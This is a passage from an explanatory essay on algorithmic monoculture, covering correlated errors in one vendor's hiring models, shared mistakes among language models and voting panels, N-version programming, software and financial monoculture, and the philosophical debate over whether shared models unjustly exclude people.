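Sharing a foundation model (a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks) had less predictable effects. In tests with celebrity photographs, models trained from scratch failed on the same people more often than models adapted from a shared one. Bommasani and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They suggest that the shared model's much broader training data kept the adapted models from learning quirks of the celebrity photographs.

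A year later, *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) analysed an audit of commercial systems that recognised spoken commands, read emotions from faces, or judged whether a text was positive or negative. The audit covered nine models and 1.7 million data points, according to Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023). On one set of spoken commands, three competing systems had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. All three failed on 12.9% of the recordings, compared with the 2.7% expected if their errors had been independent. Joint failures exceeded the rate expected from independent errors in all eleven datasets.

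Improving one product did little for the cases that every product got wrong. Amazon's system became more accurate on one set of texts between 2020 and 2021, but among the texts that both of its competitors misjudged, it corrected 78 and began to fail on another 78. Across all the improvements in the audit, cases that the other two systems got wrong made up 27% of the errors available to correct but only about 10% of the corrections.

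People also make the same mistakes as one another. Toups and colleagues compared two models with two dermatologists at telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones, and the dermatologists' results were even more homogeneous than the models'. But only the models showed a racial pattern. They failed together on patients with the darkest skin 8.2 percentage points more often than they would have if their errors were independent, and on patients with the lightest skin slightly less often.

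Some shared failures probably happen because a case is hard for everyone. The face-reading systems were more likely to fail together on photographs when people disagreed about the emotion shown, though they also failed together on some that nearly everyone found clear. Toups and colleagues estimated that difficulty alone could produce the overall pattern only if about a quarter of the cases were roughly three and a half times as error-prone as the average, which they consider extreme. They also point out that a case can be hard for one kind of model but easy for a person, and that someone whom no voice assistant understands is shut out whatever the reason.

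### One vendor and 156 employers

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) followed real people from one employer to the next, which none of the work above did. The screening vendor pymetrics made this possible by giving the researchers its records from December 2018 to December 2022. The records cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The vendor could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but could not veto their findings.

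Applicants to these employers play 12 or 16 short online games, which are supposed to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thought. To build a model for a job, pymetrics takes the game results of at least 50 people who already do that job for the employer, and trains the model to distinguish these results from random profiles in its database. The model then scores each applicant between 0 and 1 and recommends those above 0.5.

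On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications. Each position drew about 2,400 applications, so the researchers assume that recruiters rarely looked at those without a recommendation and count them as rejections. When all of a person's applications count as rejections, they call it systemic rejection.

Some systemic rejection would happen by bad luck. If four positions each reject 41.8% of applicants and decide independently, they will all reject the same person with probability

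0.418 × 0.418 × 0.418 × 0.418 ≈ 0.03, or 3%

The actual figure was 10% among the people who applied for four positions and 4% among those who applied for ten. For ten applications, the same calculation gives about 0.02%.

The study's own baseline is more careful because it uses the rejection rate of each position a person applied for. This can make a large difference. Suppose half of all applicants choose positions that reject 60% of people, and the other half choose positions that reject 23.6%. The average is still 41.8%, but the chance of four independent rejections rises from 3% to 6.6%. Even with this correction, systemic rejection was more common than the baseline predicted, whatever the number of applications.

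Applying more widely helped, but much less than it would have if the decisions had been independent. Between four and ten applications, the systemic rejection rate fell by about 14% with each extra application, compared with 58% in the rough calculation, which assumes independence.

### A comparison with fictitious applicants

Employers might reject the same people this often even without shared software. To find out, Bommasani and colleagues used data from *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), for which Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 of the largest American companies. The companies contacted about 24% of the applicants within 30 days. Each résumé generally went to only one job, so Bommasani and colleagues treated applications as one person's if they had the same name and matched on details such as race, age group and club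 memberships.

| Applications | pymetrics: rejected by all | pymetrics: rough independent rate | Fictitious applicants: contacted by none | Fictitious applicants: independent rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 3% | 28.9% | 33.3% |
| 10 | 4% | 0.02% | 3.2% | 6.4% |

A statistical test of the fictitious applicants' results, covering every number of applications from 1 to 25, found no more deviation from independence than chance would produce. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data may therefore be distinctive to screening by one provider.

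The comparison can't establish this, because the economists designed the fictitious applicants to be alike. They assigned characteristics at random, which left hardly anything about any one applicant for several employers to dislike. J-PAL's *Characterizing Firm-Level Discrimination in the United States*, a summary of the experiment, reports that political clubs, academic clubs and associate degrees made no significant difference to the contact rate. Distinctively Black names reduced it by 2.1 percentage points, but a gap of that size would barely affect the measure. If half of the applicants had such names and employers otherwise decided independently, the share of applicants whom none of four employers contacted would rise from 33.36% to 33.40%.

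Real applicants differ much more. Suppose half of them have a 17% chance of rejection at each position and the other half have a 66.6% chance. The average is still 41.8%. Even if the four decisions about each person were independent, 9.9% of applicants would be rejected at all four positions, almost exactly the observed figure. The researchers had no outside measure of applicant quality, so they could not test whether such differences explain the result.

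The two datasets differ in other ways. The experiment covered entry-level jobs in the United States, while the pymetrics records include jobs up to director level around the world. Some of the companies in the experiment probably used screening software themselves, and contacting an applicant comes after recommending one. A better comparison would follow the same real applicants through employers that use different vendors.

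### What if everyone applied everywhere?

Researchers usually can't learn how an employer would have treated someone who never applied. But if the employer uses a deterministic model, they can run it on that person's stored game results. Bommasani and colleagues asked pymetrics to score a random sample of 1,000 applicants on 495 of its models, and obtained results for 939 of the applicants.

No applicant failed every model, which is reassuring, but the one with the fewest recommendations received only 52, or 11% of the total. Such a low count shows how much the models agreed. If each model had independently recommended about half of the applicants, nearly everyone would have received between 215 and 280 recommendations.

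Because all the models scored the same stored games, any disagreement about a person must have come from the models. They evidently disagreed quite often, so using one vendor did not mean using one model. Gorecki and Hardt (2025) reached a similar middle position in *Monoculture or Multiplicity* after testing 50 language models. The models resembled one another but rarely left anyone without a favourable result.

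But nobody applies for 495 jobs, so the researchers also built a more realistic list of models for each applicant. It contained the models that had scored her, plus every model that shared at least one applicant with them. For example, if someone who applied for the same banking job had also applied for a consulting job, the consulting model went on her list. The lists averaged 145 models, and the researchers drew random sets of applications from them.

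An applicant needed 25 applications to bring the chance of systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. A person who can apply only in one town or during a few weeks of unemployment may never reach 25, and a recommendation would get her only as far as a recruiter. The number of applications needed might be higher in practice, because one model sometimes screens applicants for different positions.

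### Racial disparities that averages hide

Bommasani and colleagues used the same records to check whether the models recommended some racial groups less often than others. Under the "four-fifths rule", American regulators may investigate a hiring process if it selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most-selected group and the gap is statistically significant. Such a gap is called adverse impact.

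Among applicants who reported their race, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applications. The Black rate is 90% of the white rate, so the vendor's models comfortably pass the test when all positions are combined. But applicants seek particular jobs, and the American guidelines apply the test to each job separately.

Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 white people apply for a warehouse job, and the same numbers apply for a job in finance. The warehouse model recommends 600 Black and 500 white applicants, and the finance model recommends 360 Black and 500 white applicants. Across both jobs, the recommendation rate for Black applicants is 96% of the rate for white applicants, but in finance alone it is 72%. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Smith that this was roughly the pattern they found.

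When they tested each position separately, the results were as follows.

| | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact against the group | 10.6% | 5.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| The group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Extra recommendations if those positions had matched the most-selected group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 | 647 | 1,519 |

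Nearly 31% of Black applicants applied for at least one of the positions with these gaps, more than the share of positions suggests, because some of them attracted many applications. The percentages in the first row are corrected for gaps that would look significant by chance across hundreds of tests. Without that correction, the first-row figure for Black applicants would be 17.6%.

The true number of affected people is probably higher, because about 60% of applicants did not report their race and the researchers left out any position with fewer than 30 applicants who had reported it.

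These gaps arose even though the games collect no name, race or résumé. In a white paper, pymetrics (2023) said that it removed bias from each of its algorithms and kept checking them once they were in use. Bana guesses that behaviour in the games stands in for race. She told Smith that someone living near the poverty line, for example, may play a risk game more cautiously than someone who has never missed a meal. The models also learn from a firm's current employees, who may not be very diverse. She stressed that the study has no causal evidence for either explanation.

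Adverse impact can justify an investigation, but it does not prove that an employer broke the law. The employer may be able to show that the test serves a business need, and the researchers could not tell whether a fairer model would have served it equally well. Their finding is still a strong reason to audit each position. New York City requires bias audits of hiring algorithms, but its official example seems to pool a vendor's data from several employers, which could hide adverse impact in individual positions.

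Most positions had no adverse impact, so an applicant's race mattered more for some positions than for others. The racial gaps therefore do not show that the models all treated people alike. Systemic rejection is a separate finding about individuals, and it could occur even if every racial group had the same recommendation rate.

### Shared models or shared inputs?

Fortune (2026) reported that the vendor's algorithms were so highly correlated across employers that rejection by one company predicted rejection by the next. The correlation is real and could have several causes, but a shared model was rarely one of them. The researchers found 42 models that different companies shared, but very few people applied to two companies through the same one.

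The study also counts positions, not employers, so some of a person's ten applications may have gone to the same company. The vendor had 555 models for 1,746 positions, so some positions shared a model. If two of a person's applications went through the same model within a year, she was certain to get the same score, but the baseline treats them as separate decisions.

Nearly all the applications did share the applicant's game results. People could take the games only once every 330 days, and pymetrics reused the results for any application in that period. Suppose someone plays badly because she slept badly. *Noise* calls this occasion noise, and it would tend to average out if she took a new test for each employer. Because pymetrics reuses her results, one bad result can count against her for most of a year. Training each employer's model separately would help her only if some models gave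 less weight to the games she played badly. Otherwise, she would need a chance to play again.

The models were also built in a similar way. All of them used game results as inputs and learned to separate employees from random profiles in the vendor's database. If the games don't measure something that makes people good at their jobs, every model will miss it.

The remaining possibility, which the vendor's scores alone can't rule out, is that some applicants were poor candidates for most of the jobs they wanted. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) show how much a finding of excessive agreement depends on the baseline. In data on language models, the apparent excess shrank sharply, and sometimes disappeared, once they allowed some questions to be harder than others. The equivalent for job applicants would be to allow some people to be weaker candidates than others.

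Adjusting for difficulty can also hide errors that models share. Jo and colleagues trained 40 models of one type to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. When they analysed only those models, the errors looked almost unrelated, because the calculation attributed every shared mistake to the difficulty of the case. The correlation became visible when they added models of other types, which got some of the "difficult" cases right. The hiring records cover only one vendor's models, so if nearly all of them reject an applicant, we would need results from another vendor's models, or evidence of how she performs at work, to know whether they are right.

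The study also has limited data on long job searches. About 84% of applicants applied for only one pymetrics position, so their results cannot show any correlation across positions. The finding for four positions is solid, since 35,712 people applied for exactly four and about 3,600 of them got no recommendation. But only 522 people applied for exactly ten, and the 4% of them who got no recommendation amount to about 21 people. Those who keep applying may also be unusual, because people who find a job early tend to stop.

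Systemic rejection also doesn't mean that someone stayed unemployed. These applicants may have applied to other employers that used another vendor or none. Some of the vendor's clients sorted applicants into several grades instead of two, and the researchers could not see whom employers hired. Hedden and Raghavan argue that getting past a screen has little value for someone who doesn't then get the job, and whether shared models leave more people without work is a separate question.

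The study therefore gives good evidence that one vendor's recommendations were correlated, but much weaker evidence that using the same or similar models caused the correlation. The vendor's records might allow a partial test of whether reusing stored game results contributed to it. Someone who applies for two jobs four months apart is judged on the same games both times, while someone who waits fourteen months must play again. If double rejections are much rarer among people who played again, the stored results probably explain part of the excess, and pymetrics could reduce it by letting applicants retake the games. If double rejections are about equally common in both groups, the likelier causes are lasting differences between applicants or a weakness in the games.

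## Do different AI models make different mistakes?

Models from one vendor assessed all the applicants in the pymetrics records, so an obvious remedy is for employers to buy from different vendors. A single organisation can also buy several models and have them vote or check one another's work. Both plans depend on the models making different mistakes, because a second model that repeats the first one's errors gives no protection against them.

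### Agreeing on the wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on more than 350 language models. Two of their three datasets came from public leaderboards that record models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Hugging Face's leaderboard supplied 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's HELM supplied 71 models and 14,042 questions. For the third, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of these 1,800 pairs by hand.

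Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so Kim and colleagues took only the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. HELM's questions have three wrong options, so models that chose among them at random would agree a third of the time. The models actually agreed 60% of the time. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, where most questions have nine wrong options, models agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. One Google model and one from the company Writer have no publicly stated connection, yet they gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

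For the résumés, the researchers measured how far each model's rating differed from the human rating. These differences had a correlation of about 0.65 between two models of average accuracy from different companies. Part of this correlation may come from errors in the human ratings. If a person misjudged a résumé, every model that judged it correctly would appear to err in the same direction.

Models agreed on wrong answers more often when they came from the same company or were more accurate. In a statistical analysis of HELM, sharing a company added about 2 percentage points to the agreement rate. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the predicted rate rose from 60% to 74%. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, a shared company or design mattered somewhat more than accuracy.

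Kim and colleagues suggest that models are converging as they improve. A less worrying explanation is that accurate models make few errors, mostly on questions with a very plausible wrong option. They acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to correct than others, and that better models may choose the closer ones more often. Mistakes in the answer key would have a similar effect, since good models would agree on a correct answer that the key marks as wrong.

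The researchers also simulated firms that advertise the same job and each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms decided independently, only about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. If all the firms used the same model, 75% would get none. When each firm picked one of the language models at random, about 20% got none. Using different models prevented most of the exclusion, but still left out far more applicants than independent decisions would have. Some of the excluded applicants were probably a poor fit for the job.

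### Fifteen models on Colombian law

Many of those models are now old. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, on questions that legal experts had checked. On the 305 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options, the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

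The best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% of these questions right. A majority vote of all 15 models got 84.3% right, even though at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. The average model scored 74.6% and the vote beat 11 of the 15, so someone who didn't know which model was best would have done well to take a vote. Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting does not help is therefore too strong. But if 15 models with that average accuracy erred independently, a majority would be right about 98% of the time, so shared errors removed most of the vote's potential benefit.

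A few of the shared failures came from the test itself. Some of the hardest questions were about a document the models did not have, and one offered the self-contradictory option "thirty percent (10%)". On other hard questions, the correct answer was "none of the above" or "both", and the models chose a more concrete option.

Manrique and colleagues also found that a model's answers were more like those of equally capable models than those of other models from the same company. Claude Opus's answers, for instance, were closer to Gemini's than to Claude Sonnet's. This comparison is weaker evidence of shared mistakes than the 87% figure because it includes correct answers too.

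### Why more votes may not help

If the correlation between any two models' errors is ρ, then a vote of N models is worth roughly as much as

N ÷ [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

independent votes. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, gives the example of eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3, which are worth only 2.6 independent ones. Even a million attempts would be worth about 3.3, since the formula approaches 1/ρ as N grows. The study tried to reduce the correlation by giving each attempt a different strategy, such as starting with small cases or working backwards, but this did not help.

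However, correlation does not always stop a vote from reaching the right answer. Suppose each question has two possible answers. On 80% of the questions, each model is right with probability 0.9, but on the other 20% a misleading detail lowers this to 0.3. A single model is then right 78% of the time. A very large vote gets nearly all of the first group right and nearly all of the second group wrong, so its accuracy is 80%, and adding more models does not raise it. If the misleading detail lowered the probability only to 0.6, a single model would be right 84% of the time and a large enough vote would almost always be right. *Odds Law* (2026) proves in general that the error rate of a very large vote equals the share of cases on which each model is more likely to be wrong than right.

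When there are many possible answers, a vote can succeed even if most models are wrong. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that this happens when the wrong answers scatter. If 30% of models solve a sum correctly and the others give dozens of different wrong totals, the correct total still gets the most votes. In the Colombian test, however, the wrong votes mostly went to the same option.

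Voting is sometimes slightly more accurate than the best single model. *Hidden Clones* (2026) combined 17 models that answer questions about images and got 86.70% right, compared with 86.29% for the best one. But on 2.5% of the questions, the best model was right and the majority outvoted it. Five of the 17 models came from one family and tended to make the same mistakes, so a single mistake could get five votes.

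An organisation might instead ask one model to check another's answer, but shared errors make this check less reliable too. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) found a related weakness in twelve models that received answers from outside sources, such as a calculator. A faulty calculator might, for example, return 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127. A model was more likely to accept such an error if it was already likely to make the same one. Such errors therefore reduced the models' accuracy more than random errors that occurred equally often.

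A panel of models can also use a rule other than a simple majority. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) used votes from 28 language models to work out how many models should have to agree when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. A lender that loses more on a bad loan than it earns on a good one might require four approvals out of five instead of three. It would then make fewer bad loans but reject more good borrowers, and would still make any bad loan that all five models approved.

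### How much agreement should we expect?

A claim that models agree too much needs a baseline for how much they ought to agree. The simplest baseline uses only their accuracy. If two models have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and err independently, they should be both right or both wrong on a share of questions equal to

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Suppose half the questions on a test are easy and half are hard. Two unrelated models each have a 90% chance of getting an easy question right and a 50% chance of getting a hard one right, so each is right 70% of the time.

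| | Both right | Both wrong | Total agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 81% | 1% | 82% |
| Hard questions | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Whole test | 53% | 13% | 66% |
| Baseline using only the 70% accuracy | 49% | 9% | 58% |

The models agree 8 percentage points more often than the baseline predicts, although they have nothing in common except the test. This excess disappears if the baseline accounts for some test questions being harder than others.

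Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only questions that both models got wrong, but their baseline treats every wrong option as equally likely to be chosen. If one of three wrong options accounts for 80% of the mistakes and the others for 10% each, two unrelated models that are both wrong will agree 66% of the time (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²), which is more than the 60% observed on HELM. Jo and colleagues accounted for the popularity of each option as well as the difficulty of each question when they reanalysed both leaderboards, which is why so much of the apparent excess agreement disappeared.

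However, Jo and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement, in which case no data could show that models are too alike. They advise researchers to decide on theoretical grounds which causes of agreement to treat as expected, then check whether other reasonable choices lead to the same conclusion. Their own results for HELM were inconclusive. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, the models fell into two groups that seemed to reflect who had developed them more than what they were good at. Jo and colleagues take this as evidence of some real monoculture.

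In the example, both models are wrong on the same 13% of questions instead of 9%, so the second model gives less protection than its accuracy suggests, whatever the reason for the overlap. But the reason affects what a company considering a second model should do next. A model trained differently might correct errors that come from shared training. If a question is hard for every model, the company probably needs better information or a human expert.

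### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers faced the same problem long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write several versions of a program from the same specification, and the computer runs them all and takes a vote. The safety calculations assumed that the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in the 1980s in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

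Researchers asked students at two American universities to write a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 tests to be accepted. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases. Six never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, about ten times as often as expected if they failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed together.

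The programmers independently made some of the same mistakes. Four of them assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's rounding. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders. About half of the faults involved at least two programs, and the shared faults found in a preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities.

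Voting would still have helped a great deal. By the paper's counts, a program chosen at random failed about 700 times in the million cases. Among three programs chosen at random, at least two failed on the same case about 37 times on average, so a vote would have cut failures by a factor of about 19. If the failures had been independent, at least two would have failed on the same case only about once. An engineer who assumed independence would have been right to install three versions but would have greatly overestimated their safety.

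N-version programming stayed rare because each extra version cost about as much as the first. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with it again, now that language models can write programs cheaply. But if one model writes all the versions, they may well share more faults than the students' programs did.

### When everyone runs the same software

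*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) made the best-known case against software monoculture. Nearly all desktop computers ran Microsoft's operating system, so an attack that worked on one would work on most of the others. The report compared this to planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out, and argued that critical infrastructure should depend less on a single supplier.

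Shared software can also fail without an attacker. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. These were less than 1% of all Windows computers, but they included machines at airlines, banks and hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many machines by hand. The update did not affect Mac or Linux computers, so organisations that used a mixture kept some machines running.

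Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 report, later listed weaknesses in its argument in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier on Security, 2010). He wrote that one operating system set up by experts is much safer than two set up by less expert staff. He also thought that two systems are hardly better than one. In his comparison, diversity protects potatoes in South America because farmers there grow hundreds of varieties.

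The computer scientists Ken Birman and Fred Schneider reached a similar view after a 2007 workshop for the US Air Force, which planned to put nearly identical software on its desktop computers. The workshop report, Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, distinguishes three kinds of attack:

- Configuration attacks exploit mistakes in how someone has set up a computer. A monoculture helps to prevent these, because experts can prepare one setup carefully and use it everywhere.
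- Technology attacks exploit flaws in the software itself. A monoculture makes these worse, because every computer has the same flaws.
- Trust attacks exploit the way computers on a network trust one another. Diversity can make these worse, because an attacker who breaks into the weakest system may be able to reach the rest.

The report recommended going ahead with the standard software because the workshop assumed, with no data to confirm it, that configuration attacks were the most common. It predicted that attackers would turn to technology attacks next, and recommended automatic diversity, in which each computer randomly rearranges where a program keeps its data in memory. An attack written for one arrangement will then usually crash the program instead of taking control of it, though a crash can still be serious, as the CrowdStrike failure showed. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The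 Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, call the combination of a monoculture and automatic diversity a very sensible defence.

Part of this argument carries over to AI models. An employer may well be safer with one model it has tested thoroughly than with three it has barely tested. But automatic diversity changes only details that users never see, such as how a program's memory is arranged, and every copy still gives the same answers. If a hiring model wrongly rejects someone, every copy will make the same mistake.

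### Shared models in finance

Financial regulators worry that firms with similar models will make the same mistake at the same time. In April 2025, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warned that common weaknesses in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks and misprice credit. More advanced AI trading strategies could also lead firms to act more alike. If many funds sell the same asset at once, its price falls further, which may force others to sell.

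So far, regulators have little data on how likely this is. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national regulators, surveyed financial authorities for *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). It received 28 responses, covering 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Most respondents collected data on how firms use AI, but few collected any on whether AI use makes market behaviour more correlated. Only a few asked firms to rank the risk from herding and common models against other risks. The Board also noted that firms seemed to make only limited use of generative AI for critical functions.

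In April 2026, Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reported that the Bank was running simulations of herding that could worsen a sell-off. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) describe a workshop on a related risk, that firms relying on the same technology could all suffer when it fails.

In one experiment, AI models were less prone than people to herding, which means ignoring one's own information and following the crowd. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, had language models repeat classic laboratory studies of investment decisions, in which each participant has some private information about an asset and can see what others have done. People often herd in these studies, but the models relied mostly on their private information, so Hansen and Lee suggest that AI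 investment advice could lead to fewer price bubbles. However, the researchers could make the models herd by explicitly guiding them to maximise profit, and the models showed human-like biases in some variations of the experiment.

This result is reassuring about models copying other traders, but correlated errors don't require copying. If fifty funds give the same model the same news, they may all receive a recommendation to sell. Participants in the laboratory studies receive different private information, which removes much of this danger. A more direct test would give many trading agents the same public news and compare a market where they all use one model with a market where they use models from different companies.

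## Is society worse off when everyone uses the same model?

Buying models from different companies reduces shared mistakes but does not eliminate them. Society does not necessarily gain from this variety, because a job denied to one applicant usually goes to another.

### When arbitrary rejection becomes a wrong

Creel and Hellman, in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), argue that arbitrary decisions become a moral concern when they shut people out of a broad range of opportunities, even if those people do not belong to any one race, gender or other social group. In their view, an arbitrary decision is not usually a moral problem in itself. Suppose an employer's software marks down every résumé laid out in two columns, though the layout has nothing to do with the job. A rejected applicant had no particular right to that job, and she can try elsewhere. But if most employers use the same software,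 or different software trained on the same data, the same rule can get her rejected by most of them.

The conference version, *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2021), points out that one system can replace thousands of human deciders. Some of their criteria were arbitrary too, but they varied from person to person, so an applicant rejected because of one manager's prejudice could hope that the next manager didn't share it. Hedden and Raghavan mention Kyle Behm, whose case Cathy O'Neil described in a 2016 book. Employer after employer rejected him, and he eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently picked up on his mental health condition.

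In an unpublished manuscript that Hedden and Raghavan discuss, Creel adds a test for when such a system is unjust. The people it shuts out could reasonably reject it if some cheap and feasible alternative would reduce the exclusion rather than just move it to other people.

### The same number of jobs

Hedden and Raghavan reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, any alternative just moves the exclusion to other people. In their example, there are three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms that each hire one person. Firm 1 chooses first, and Firm 2 takes its favourite of the remaining two.

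If the firms share a model, it can rank the candidates in six ways. C goes without a job when she comes last, which happens in 2 of the 6. If each firm has its own model, there are 6 × 6 = 36 possible pairs of rankings, and C goes without in two situations:

- Firm 1 ranks A first (two of its six rankings) and Firm 2 ranks B above C (three of its six), which gives 2 × 3 = 6 pairs.
- Firm 1 ranks B first and Firm 2 ranks A above C, which gives another 6.

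That makes 12 of 36, the same one-in-three chance as before. With separate models, C can miss out even if both rank her second. If Firm 1's order is A, C, B and Firm 2's is B, C, A, the firms hire A and B.

When the number of jobs is fixed, separate models don't let more people in than a shared one, because employers have to raise their pass marks. Suppose five employers together have jobs for half of all applicants and share a model that passes half. If they switched to five independent models that each passed half, about 97% of applicants would pass at least one, which is more than the employers could hire. They would have to raise their pass marks until each model passed only about 13%. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2024) proves that the pass mark is always higher with separate models in a market of this kind.

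### Where the reply is weaker

The reply is less convincing for loans. Hedden and Raghavan treat lending as roughly similar to hiring, since creditors have limited money to lend and a homeowner can't usually take out two mortgages on one house. But a lender that finds more creditworthy applicants can often raise more money, for instance by selling loans to Fannie Mae. In the earlier example of three lenders, independent errors cut the share of creditworthy people whom all three reject from 20% to 0.8%, and nobody else has to lose a loan. The reply fails for a welfare benefit that the state owes to everyone who qualifies.

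The answer also depends on what counts as an opportunity. Suppose ten firms each have time to interview ten people. If they share a screening model, they may all interview the same ten, but with separate models they could interview up to 100. The number of jobs is the same, but many more people get heard by a human, which Creel counts as the opportunity. Hedden and Raghavan disagree. They say a sports team that misses the playoffs still had a chance at the start of the season. They see little value in an interview that doesn't lead to a job, apart from some practice and confidence.

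That may be right if interviewers only confirm the model's ranking, but an interviewer can also notice something the model missed. Hedden and Raghavan leave this out because they study firms that hire entirely by algorithm. They treat this as the extreme case and reason that if it is fairly harmless, milder forms of sharing probably are too. But when people make the final choice, a shared screen causes a harm that the extreme case doesn't include, because it keeps the same applicants away from every interviewer who might have corrected the model's mistake. The hiring records that Bommasani and colleagues studied come from this kind of screening.

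The number of jobs also doesn't determine who gets them. If every available model had an extreme bias against some group, a shared model would be certain to shut out a whole group, while separate models might not. If no model were that biased, a shared model couldn't shut out a whole group, but separate models occasionally could, by accident. Hedden and Raghavan find neither assumption obviously more realistic. But a shared model could do a lot of harm without shutting out a whole group, for example by halving the group's chances.

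They also consider whether a shared model would leave the same people jobless year after year. It might if its ranking never changed, but separate models can do the same even when their rankings change completely. For example, if Firm 1 ranks the candidates A, B, C and Firm 2 ranks them C, B, A, the firms hire A and C, and B is left out. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, B is left out again.

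### Two firms and one better model

Employers also care about who gets the jobs, and a shared model can make them worse at choosing. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, analyse two firms that each hire one person. Each firm can rank the candidates using either its own recruiter, who judges independently of the other firm's recruiter, or a more accurate model that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available.

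Suppose one candidate is outstanding and the rest are equally ordinary. A recruiter ranks her first 50% of the time, and the model ranks her first 70% of the time. Otherwise, each ranks her last. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring her, averaged over the cases where the firm hires first and where it hires second.

| | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the model |
|---|---|---|
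| Firm uses its recruiter | 37.5% | 32.5% |
| Firm uses the model | 52.5% | 35% |

Each firm does better with the model whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 35% chance of hiring her, compared with 37.5% if both had kept their recruiters. The chance that one of them hires her falls from 75% to 70%, because when the model misses her, both firms do, whereas a second recruiter would have judged her independently. That chance would be highest, at 85%, if only one firm used the model, but the other would then want to switch.

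This trap exists only when the model is slightly better than the recruiters. If it recognised the outstanding candidate more than 75% of the time, two firms sharing it would do better than two firms using their own recruiters. If it recognised her less than about 67% of the time, a firm whose rival had the model would rather keep its recruiter.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that for any level of human accuracy, some more accurate model creates the trap if two conditions hold. The first is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second. This makes a fresh ranking more useful than a shared one to the firm that hires second. The other condition is that this firm does better on average when the first firm uses a less accurate ranking.

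Both conditions always hold in the Mallows model, a standard description of ranking errors in which rankings with more pairs in the wrong order are less likely. They also hold for three candidates if the errors in their scores follow a bell curve. But they can fail. In the Plackett–Luce model, another standard description, sharing a ranking has no effect and a firm should always use the most accurate ranking it can get. Kleinberg and Raghavan also found a case with 15 candidates in which a firm did better by using the same ranking as its rival than by using an equally accurate independent one.

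The losses they calculated for particular cases are small. In one example with three candidates, the firms' combined result was about 4% worse with the model than with human evaluators. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's average hire was worth 0.551 with the model and 0.552 without it.

### When many noisy scores find the best people

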